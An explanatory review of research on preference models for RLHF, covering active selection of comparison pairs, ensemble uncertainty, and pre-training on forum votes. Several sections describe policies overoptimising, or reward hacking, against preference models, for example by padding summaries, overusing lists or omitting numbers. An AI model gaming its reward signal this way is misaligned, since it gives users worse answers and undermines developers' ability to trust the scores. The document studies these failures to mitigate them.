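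Thompson sampling searches for the best answers by drawing one model from the ensemble at random and selecting the answer it scores highest. Over many draws, labels go to answers that at least some of the models rate as the best, and almost none go to answers that all of them rate as poor. Double Thompson sampling draws two models and has annotators compare their top-scoring answers. The preference model may never learn how bad answers rank among themselves, but that hardly matters for best-of-n.

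### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used the variance rule on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. They trained three preference models, sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most. To test the rule, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs. In this test, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

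Christiano and colleagues call the rule "a crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving, reviewing the same experiments, count an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Collecting all the labels at the start of training was more clearly harmful. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The preference model had seen only early play and had learned only part of the true reward.

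### No benefit on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested whether active learning also helps when the preference model is a fine-tuned language model. They started with 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, hid the labels, and used each selection rule to choose 4,096 to reveal. For each choice, they drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the pair that the rule ranked highest. They tried the least-confident rule, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling, running each five times with different random seeds on preference models with 417 million parameters. None of the rules produced significantly more accurate models than random choice, either on new Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

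The paper attributes the least-confident rule's result to noise in human judgements, which varies a lot from pair to pair in this dataset and is often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty. But the other two rules should have avoided this problem. Either the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, the rules used good estimates badly, or all the pairs were about equally informative.

To check the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" preference model on all the human labels and used it to label data for new ensembles. Because they knew the oracle's exact probability for every pair, they could measure the error in each ensemble's predictions and compare it with the disagreement among the ensemble's members. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even then, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.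 The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, but this didn't help identify the pairs they got wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the copies close to each other, so they make the same mistakes. If so, pretraining and active learning, which are both meant to save labels, interfere with each other. The oracle experiment supports the claim that the estimates were poor, but it doesn't establish why, since Gleave and Irving did not train an ensemble from separately pretrained models for comparison.

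They also warn that a fixed pool of pairs may understate the benefit. The rules could only select from existing comparisons, while a developer who generates new summaries might find more informative pairs. Summarisation is also a narrower task than open-ended conversation, so random selection may be unusually hard to improve on.

### A positive result from the same data

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, went back to the same human comparisons and did save labels. They blame the earlier failure partly on poor uncertainty estimates and partly on redundancy. Developers usually send annotators a whole batch of pairs before retraining. If several pairs are nearly the same, they all look informative until the model has learned from one of them. Melo and colleagues therefore add a term for variety:

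selection score = information gain + β × entropy of the chosen prompts

Here entropy measures how spread out the prompts are. The entropy term favours prompts whose embeddings are far from those already in the training set, and β sets its weight. The algorithm updates this term after every pick, so choosing one prompt immediately makes its near-duplicates less likely to be picked next. The information gain stays fixed until the next retraining. Melo and colleagues estimate it with an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model.

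Their method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on the news summaries. Because these are real human labels, this is the most direct evidence that active learning can save annotators' time. It is less clear how much of the saving comes from uncertainty, because the method also selects for variety, which requires no preference labels or ensemble.

Redundancy may not fully explain the earlier null result either, since Gleave and Irving drew 16 random pairs for each choice, which already made near-duplicates less likely. The two studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy, while Melo and colleagues report the probability the model gives to the human choices, which can improve without any change in accuracy.

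### Generating new answers to compare

Two Google DeepMind studies did not use a fixed pool. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues had a small language model, Gemini Nano, write 100 answers to each prompt and chose two for comparison. The preference model was an ensemble of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's embeddings. They evaluated it by having it pick the best of 100 answers (best-of-n) and measuring how often its pick beat an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

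Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels on answers that earlier feedback had already shown to be poor. They also tried a rule that favours high-scoring answers without using uncertainty. It was the best of the rules that rely on a single score, but double Thompson sampling did much better. The advantage of double Thompson sampling therefore did not come only from concentrating on good answers.

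However, all of these labels came from a larger preference model, not from people. Dwaracherla and colleagues had trained this model on Anthropic's human comparisons to simulate annotators. They converted its scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and drew each label at random from those probabilities. Two labels drawn for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time. But this noise exactly followed the formula built into the learning model, and real people's choices may not follow it.

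*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to training the policy itself, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 heads predicts the preference for every possible pair. A simulated annotator then labels the pair whose predictions vary most across the heads. For one prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, this rule chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labeling it would reveal almost nothing about which content people prefer.

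The new method updates both the preference model and the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training on 200,000, in which all the answers come from the starting policy. The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold reduction in labels comes from extrapolating the fitted curves to one million labels for the new method and one billion for conventional training.

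Uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that updated both models continually but chose two of the 16 answers at random to compare. This version did much better than conventional training, and the variance rule improved results further. This agrees with the Atari experiments, where labels on the agent's current behaviour were much more useful than labels collected at the start of training. Continual updating may also explain why the variance rule did so well here after falling behind in the earlier study, because an improving policy produces fewer poor answers on which the rule could waste labels.

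### Large gaps can be more useful than uncertainty

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of answers and found that the standard uncertainty rules can do worse than choosing pairs at random. They had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, used each method to choose two answers per prompt, and had a large language model compare them in place of human annotators. They then trained a preference model and a separate policy on each dataset. They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it directly on the comparisons.

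The table gives results for six of the nine methods. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5. The gains are improvements over the untrained starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the preference model.

| How the pair was chosen | Average score, better answer | Average score, worse answer | Policy gain | Preference model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
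| Most uncertain preference | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst, by Thompson sampling | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but paired them with other excellent answers, so the policy had little contrast to learn from. The two rules that select for large gaps did much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

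It is doubtful that the uncertainty estimates explain this result. The last method in the table estimates no uncertainty and needs no labels. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It produced the largest policy gain with DPO, but it did badly at training preference models and lost much of its advantage under two other policy-training methods. None of the nine methods picks the pair with the largest gap in average predicted scores alone, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the uncertainty estimates added.

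The rules' ensemble was built on one of the Skywork preference models that *RewardUQ* also used, so it could already tell good answers from bad ones before it received any new labels. The reported savings don't count the 26 million pairs used to train that model.

It is uncertain whether these selection rules produce better preference models than random choice. The two large-gap rules lead in the table, but when Melikidze and colleagues repeated them with five random seeds, their average preference-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. The policy gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but remained more than twice the gain from random pairs.

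### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the number of pairs available. Gleave and Irving's rules picked one pair out of 16. With 100 answers to a prompt there are 4,950 possible pairs, and even 16 answers give 120, so a rule has many more chances to find an informative one. This explanation fits Gleave and Irving's warning about fixed pools. However, generating many answers takes compute, so a tenfold reduction in labels cuts the total cost by less than tenfold.

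The similarity of ensemble members explains Gleave and Irving's result less fully than it first appeared to. Melo and colleagues and Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only small networks, or heads, on top of it, so their ensemble members shared even more than Gleave and Irving's did, yet both methods saved labels. Deliberately keeping the members different may have helped. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalised each head for moving away from its random starting point, and Asghari and colleagues added a fixed random network to each head.

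The result also depends on the measure of success. Gleave and Irving tested accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, whereas the DeepMind studies tested whether the system produced better answers. A rule that concentrates on the best answers can improve the system's answers without improving accuracy on ordinary pairs.

The largest savings also come from experiments with simulated annotators, for which every pair is equally easy to read. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that pairs chosen only for informativeness can be hard for people to answer, but adds that information gain tends to select easier pairs than some other selection rules do. If annotators take longer on the selected pairs or guess more often, the savings shrink.

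## Does acting on uncertainty stop a policy from exploiting errors?

Uncertainty estimates could limit overoptimisation if they are high for the answers that a preference model overrates. A developer could then lower the reward for those answers or get a second opinion.

### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose five preference models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, score three answers to one prompt. The developer has centred the scores to remove each model's arbitrary constant. Answer C is bad, but all five models rate it highly.

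| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, −4 | 4 | −4 | 2.4 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the policy can write only A or B, it writes B under the mean and A under the two cautious rules. A is the right choice if the fifth model's −4 reflects a real flaw in B, but if that model is wrong, the user gets a worse answer. B's mean is 1 higher than A's and its variance is 16, so the variance rule selects A only if its multiplier is above 1/16.

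Once the policy can also write C, all three rules pick C. The models agree about it completely, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can change how much each model counts. Each starts with a weight of 1/5. The adversary wants to make the weighted average score as low as possible, but pays a price c for each unit of KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

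cautious score = minimum over weights of (weighted average score + c × KL(new weights, equal weights))

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the adversary should give a model with score r a weight proportional to exp(−r/c), so the models with low scores count for more. Substituting these weights back in gives

cautious score = −c × log(average of exp(−r/c))

If c is very large, the adversary can't afford to change the weights, and the result is the mean. As c approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula expands to

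cautious score = mean − variance / (2c) + further terms

The further terms depend on how lopsided or heavy-tailed the scores are. They vanish if the uncertainty is Gaussian (a bell curve), and the variance rule is then exact, with a multiplier of 1/(2c). The paper then sets c equal to λ, the strength of the KL penalty in policy training. The uncertainty penalty becomes the variance divided by 2λ, so the developer no longer has a multiplier to tune.

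B's scores look nothing like a bell curve, so for B the variance rule is only an approximation.

| Price c | Exact cautious score of B | Mean − variance / (2c) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 2.40 |
| 1 | −2.39 | −4.00 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −12.00 |

The last value, −12, is far below the lowest score from any of the five models, so no reweighting of them could produce it. The paper still recommends the variance rule for small ensembles, because they have too few members to estimate the further terms. With five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%.

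The paper acknowledges that setting c equal to λ is a simplification. λ limits how far the policy may move, while c reflects how wrong the preference models might be, and the two need not match. The paper does not test the resulting penalty, which can be very large. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the multiplier would be 50.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty either. The paper also derives a version without an adversary, which averages over the possible rewards, and there an uncertain answer gets a bonus of variance / (2λ). The case for a penalty is that a policy in training behaves somewhat like an adversary, since training pushes it toward answers that the preference model overrates.

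### Errors that differ between models

In Anthropic's test with two preference models trained on separate halves of the data, the policy eventually found errors in one model that the other did not have. Across seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger preference models were more robust.

The gap between the two models' scores shows only the errors they don't share. If both overrated the same answers, their scores would stay close while quality fell. The researchers called the test inconclusive for this reason. *Helping or Herding?* adds that both models were built from language models pretrained on the same data, so the gap may understate the problem.

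Averaging or taking the minimum should help with errors of this kind. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules using the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. The gold model in their tests had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

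In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to overoptimisation with clean or noisy labels, but the mean did with noisy ones. The variance rule worked best with a multiplier of 0.5, a hundredth of the 50 that the formula gives for a KL coefficient of 0.01. The comparison is rough because best-of-n has no KL coefficient, but it suggests that the untuned penalty could be far too severe.

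In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in gold score. With a single preference model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance.

These results favour the cautious rules, but the simulated noise was an easy test. Random label flips have no pattern, so the five members don't all learn the same error from them. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, however, every member can learn that preference.

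### Errors that all the models share

*Helping or Herding?* used human comparisons and came to a less favourable conclusion. Its Google researchers pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversation, and summarising news accurately. This gave them 25 preference models per task and size. (For the news task, they trained the models to check whether a text supports a statement, instead of training them on comparisons.)

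The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time on both the Reddit and the conversation task. Models scored each other's picks higher when they shared a pretraining seed. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members built on one pretrained model are too similar.

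The researchers then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble in best-of-n. They measured how often the chosen Reddit summary beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger preference model. At the largest size with the mean rule, the win rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. The choice of rule made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that only the mean overoptimised.

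In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds again did best. According to the larger preference model, policies trained against them overoptimised only when the ensemble members were of the smallest size. However, this evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and probably shared some of their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimisation.

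The researchers also read the policies' answers and identified five habits that even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds had rewarded:

- In conversation, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- They also copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries trained for accuracy became very short.
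- They also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

All of these are cases like answer C. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones. Every ensemble member can learn from this that longer is better, and no example shows where the advantage ends. When the policy writes summaries twice the usual length, all the members extrapolate in the same direction. The paper explains that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning takes the policy.

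Adding more members would not fix this. Suppose every member overrates list answers by 2 points and also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five members reduces the random part to about 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the 2 points remain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. As an ensemble grows to n members, the true quality of a policy trained on the mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the members' shared expectation, with the difference shrinking at a rate of 1/√n. The policy ends up as good as one trained on people's true preferences if the shared expectation is correct, but it learns any bias in that expectation.

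The theorem assumes that the members are independent draws from one training process, that scores are bounded, and that the policy is optimal for its reward and KL penalty. Such a policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and then rescales. With λ = 0.1, a shared error of one point gives an answer about 22,000 times too much weight relative to the others.

The theorem doesn't help much in deciding how many members to train, because it multiplies the remaining error by a constant that can be as large as exp(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest possible score. With m = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is about 5 billion. The paper doesn't include experiments with ensembles, so the evidence that shared errors matter in practice comes from *Helping or Herding?*.

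Pretraining a language model five times is expensive, and even an ordinary ensemble has to keep several models in memory. Weight averaging, used in a method called WARM, avoids the memory problem by fine-tuning several preference models and averaging their weights, parameter by parameter, into one model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes this as giving up information about uncertainty in exchange for robustness, since a single score has no spread. If the models differ only in a linear final layer, averaging the weights gives the same scores as the mean rule, so shared errors remain unchanged. If they differ throughout, the scores are not identical, but averaging the weights still adds no outside information about what people want. *Helping or Herding?* points out that work on weight averaging has only covered models that share their pretraining, which are less diverse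 than models pretrained separately.

### Changing how the policy learns from uncertain scores

Penalising each answer separately can be too cautious. Suppose two preference models are equally plausible, and the policy has answered two prompts. One model scores the answers 5 and 1, and the other scores them 1 and 5. Taking the minimum for each answer gives an average of 1, even though both models give an average of 3. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the single plausible model that gives the lowest average over all the policy's answers, which is 3 in this example.

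Their method, AdvPO, needs only one preference model in memory. It scores the policy's answers using the worst-case final-layer weights within a set distance of the trained ones, allowing more change in directions that the training data covers poorly. It then subtracts the score that those weights give to a set of acceptable reference answers. The policy therefore gains by improving on the reference answers, which keeps training from becoming too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better policies on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversation data. In principle, this kind of estimate could penalise answer C, because it depends on how unfamiliar an answer is and not on disagreement between models, but only if C's embedding differs from those in the training data.

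Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, address a problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO takes the scores of several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average from each score, and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training moves the policy towards or away from each answer.

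One wrong score can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords and bold type scores 20 and raises the group average to 9. The good answer then gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66, so training moves the policy away from the good answer.

Pan and colleagues train the preference model to predict a range of scores and treat a wide range as a sign of a noisy score. They then multiply each advantage by

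signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this answer)

where the signal variance is the variation within the group that remains after subtracting the average noise. If the signal variance is 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%. Unlike the variance penalty, this doesn't make uncertain answers look worse. It moves positive and negative advantages towards zero, so the policy learns less from them.

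Answers with narrower predicted ranges had more reliable scores. Among the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges, the model explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness ratings on one dataset, compared with 36% for an ordinary model on randomly chosen answers. The best competing methods reached 53%. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the prediction of ratings. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work and warn that the ranges may become unreliable if the policy's answers move far from the calibration data. A policy is also most likely to find errors to exploit when its answers are far from that data.

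### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

To correct an error that all the preference models share, a developer needs information from another source. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gets it from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise preference model on 6,766 human comparisons. They use the preference model's prediction for a pair if its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise send the pair to DeepSeek-R1. They use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which grows with distance from the training data, because even a strong judge can't resolve a true toss-up.

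The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RM-Bench is a harder benchmark that tests whether style makes a model less accurate at judging content.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent | Time, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
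| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder. But on RewardBench, sending it the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave about the same accuracy as sending a random 42.5%, in less than half the time. The exact times depend on the setup, in which the judge could handle 200 requests a minute.

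Xu and colleagues then trained policies with this system. Each policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage was its average predicted lead over the other three, so the answers didn't need separate scores. A clear verdict from the judge counted as a large lead, and a tie counted as zero. The table shows results on three benchmarks that use language models to grade the policy's answers.

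| Training | Pairs sent to judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Preference model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs sent | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
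| Random pairs sent | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from the preference model alone. Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, added another 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval. These gains are small compared with the apparent noise. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge lowered the Arena-Hard result by 1.6 points, even though the judge is more accurate than the preference model on both preference benchmarks.

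The experiment also doesn't show whether the judge prevents overoptimisation. To test this, Xu and colleagues would have had to keep training the policy and check whether its true quality eventually fell. The method never sends the judge pairs on which the preference model is confidently wrong, so answer C would reach the judge only if it looked unfamiliar enough to raise the model's uncertainty.

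### Training policies to find disagreement

The same search that exploits a preference model can reveal its errors. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train two language models to play a game against an ensemble. One writes an answer to a prompt, and the other reads it and writes an alternative to make the ensemble disagree as much as possible about which is better. The first model learns to write answers that make such disagreement hard to produce. A developer could then use the pairs with the most disagreement for active learning.

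The ensemble had five pairwise models, each trained on a different set of prompts, and a synthetic oracle replaced human annotators. Disagreement among the models was a useful but imperfect sign of error. The ensemble was right on 59.4% of pairs in the tenth with the most disagreement and 92.0% in the tenth with the least, so the models were sometimes wrong together even where they disagreed least.

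Training the two models made large disagreements more common. The researchers set a threshold that 10% of the untrained models' pairs exceeded, and after training, 33.7% did. The share of pairs that both exceeded the threshold and reversed the oracle's preference rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

However, this doesn't mean the game saves labels. The ensemble was wrong on 29.7% of the trained models' high-disagreement pairs and 34.3% of all the untrained models' pairs, so an annotator who labelled the untrained models' pairs at random would have found errors slightly more often. Both figures include near-ties, where an error matters little. The game may still find more serious errors. If we count only pairs on which the oracle had a strong preference, the share that were both wrong and above the threshold rose from 2.6% to 7.0%.

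Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the ensemble on the errors they found, so it is unknown whether retraining would make it harder to exploit. The game also gives the second model no incentive to find answers like C, because the ensemble's members do not disagree when they all make the same error.

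## Does training on one kind of preference help with another?

A developer can reduce the number of new labels needed by choosing pairs carefully, as in active learning, or by starting from judgements that people have already made for other purposes. Programmers vote on answers on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, Reddit users vote on comments, and Wikipedia editors undo vandalism. Each of these acts marks one text as better than another, and a developer can collect them at almost no cost. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange alone for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. At Gleave and Irving's rate of five minutes per comparison, one person would need about 230 years of full-time work to label that many.

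A vote for the clearest explanation of a Python error isn't direct evidence about which summary of a news story is better. Cheap votes on one task help with another only if a preference model learns something from them that applies to both.

### Pre-training on votes and edits

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained preference models in three stages. In language-model pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In preference model pre-training, it learns to score millions of public pairs. In fine-tuning, it learns from a small set of comparisons for the target task. To measure transfer, they compared these models with others that skipped the second stage but were fine-tuned on the same comparisons.

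Each Stack Exchange answer's score is log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer. An accepted answer with 30 upvotes scores 6 and an unaccepted answer with 3 upvotes scores 2, so the first wins the pair. The Reddit data contains 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differ only in the last comment, and the comment with more upvotes wins. Another 1.4 million pairs show a section of a Wikipedia page before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism, and the restored version wins.

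They fine-tuned on seven tasks: human comparisons of Reddit summaries, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and five sets of moral judgements. With 500 task pairs, pre-training on all three sources together clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Most of the tasks have little in common with forum votes, so these gains are real transfer. But only the summaries resemble the comparisons developers collect for a chat assistant, so the average is better evidence of transfer to judging text in general than to choosing between two replies.

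The result depended on adding a term to the loss during preference model pre-training that trained the model to predict the better text of each pair, word by word. Without this term, the model learned faster from the first few task labels but then fell behind models that had never seen the public pairs. Training the model only to predict the better text didn't help. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to pick the better text learns shortcuts such as length, and that predicting the text forces it to learn more about the content.

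Combining a model pre-trained on Reddit with one pre-trained on Stack Exchange was meant to make the ensemble more varied, but it raised accuracy on summaries by only about half a point.

### Why good/bad labels beat rankings

The forum data is a ranking, and a preference model's scores are a ranking too, so it seems natural to train on it directly. Askell and colleagues found that it was better to throw part of the ranking away. Suppose answer A has more votes than answer B. They replaced that one comparison with two new ones:

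| Format | Text that should score higher | Text that should score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A | B |
| Good/bad labels | GOOD: A | BAD: A |
| Good/bad labels | BAD: B | GOOD: B |

Each new comparison contains the same answer twice, with a different label in front each time. The model learns whether the label fits the answer, and doesn't have to place A and B on a common scale. Models pre-trained this way were about 5 points more accurate on average than models pre-trained on rankings after fine-tuning on 500 task pairs, and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

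The result surprised some of the team. Their explanation is that a model pre-trained on rankings learns a detailed order that may be wrong for the new task, and fine-tuning must then "unscramble" it. For instance, long answers full of code might rank highest on a programming site, but a good summary is short. Good/bad labels teach a less rigid order, so fine-tuning has less to undo.

They tested this idea on 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. They pre-trained models on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned each model on the correct order. Models pre-trained with more swaps needed more examples, and beyond some point they did worse than a model with no pre-training. Labelling the top half of the symbols good and the bottom half bad worked about as well as a moderately scrambled order.

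This shows that a wrong ranking can do harm, but the test favored the good/bad labels because they came from the correct order. The answers forum users consider good can also differ from those that are good for a new task, and relabelling doesn't fix that.

### WorldPM takes the idea to 15 million pairs

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of more data and larger models. The team, mostly at Alibaba, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Stack Exchange data gave the best results on all five preference benchmarks. On RewardBench, accuracy was 84.4% with Stack Exchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora, another question-and-answer site. Pairs from the mathematics section alone did nearly as well, at 83.3%, even though RewardBench also covers chat and safety. Pairs whose responses differed by one or two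 votes were about as useful as those that differed by more than ten.

They then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tested them before any fine-tuning. The results fell into three groups:

- **Spotting flawed answers.** Models of every size improved steadily with more data at detecting answers that were well written but off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong.
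- **Questions with a correct answer.** On coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
- **Matters of taste.** On judgements by chat users, trained annotators and GPT-4, no model kept improving with more data, and some got worse.

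The results on taste are the most troubling, because preference models are most needed where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues attribute these results partly to style. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. It was favouring longer answers, the shortcut the Anthropic team had suspected. More training reduced this bias, but chat users and GPT-4 still favoured long, heavily formatted answers, so the model agreed with them less. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. But more data still didn't help, so style can't be the whole explanation.

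Wang and colleagues write that they kept the Anthropic team's good/bad approach, but the training they describe uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss on ordinary pairs, in which the answer with more votes wins. Their results therefore don't test the good/bad relabelling, though they suggest that large models can benefit from forum votes without it or the extra text prediction.

### How long the advantage lasts

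Pre-training isn't worth doing if a developer could get the same model by collecting somewhat more task data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on three preference datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from the plain language model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy starting from WorldPM added, averaged over 18 tests after their correction for style.

| Tests | 7,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 800,000 samples |
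|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer exists (8 tests), 72B model | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Flawed answers (3 tests), 72B model | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Matters of taste (3 tests), 72B model | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety (4 tests), 72B model | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| All 18 tests, 72B model | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| All 18 tests, 7B model | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

For the 72-billion-parameter model, the advantage had almost disappeared by 800,000 samples. The smaller model kept about half of its initial gain. The benefit on matters of taste was small from the start but faded less than the benefit on questions with correct answers.

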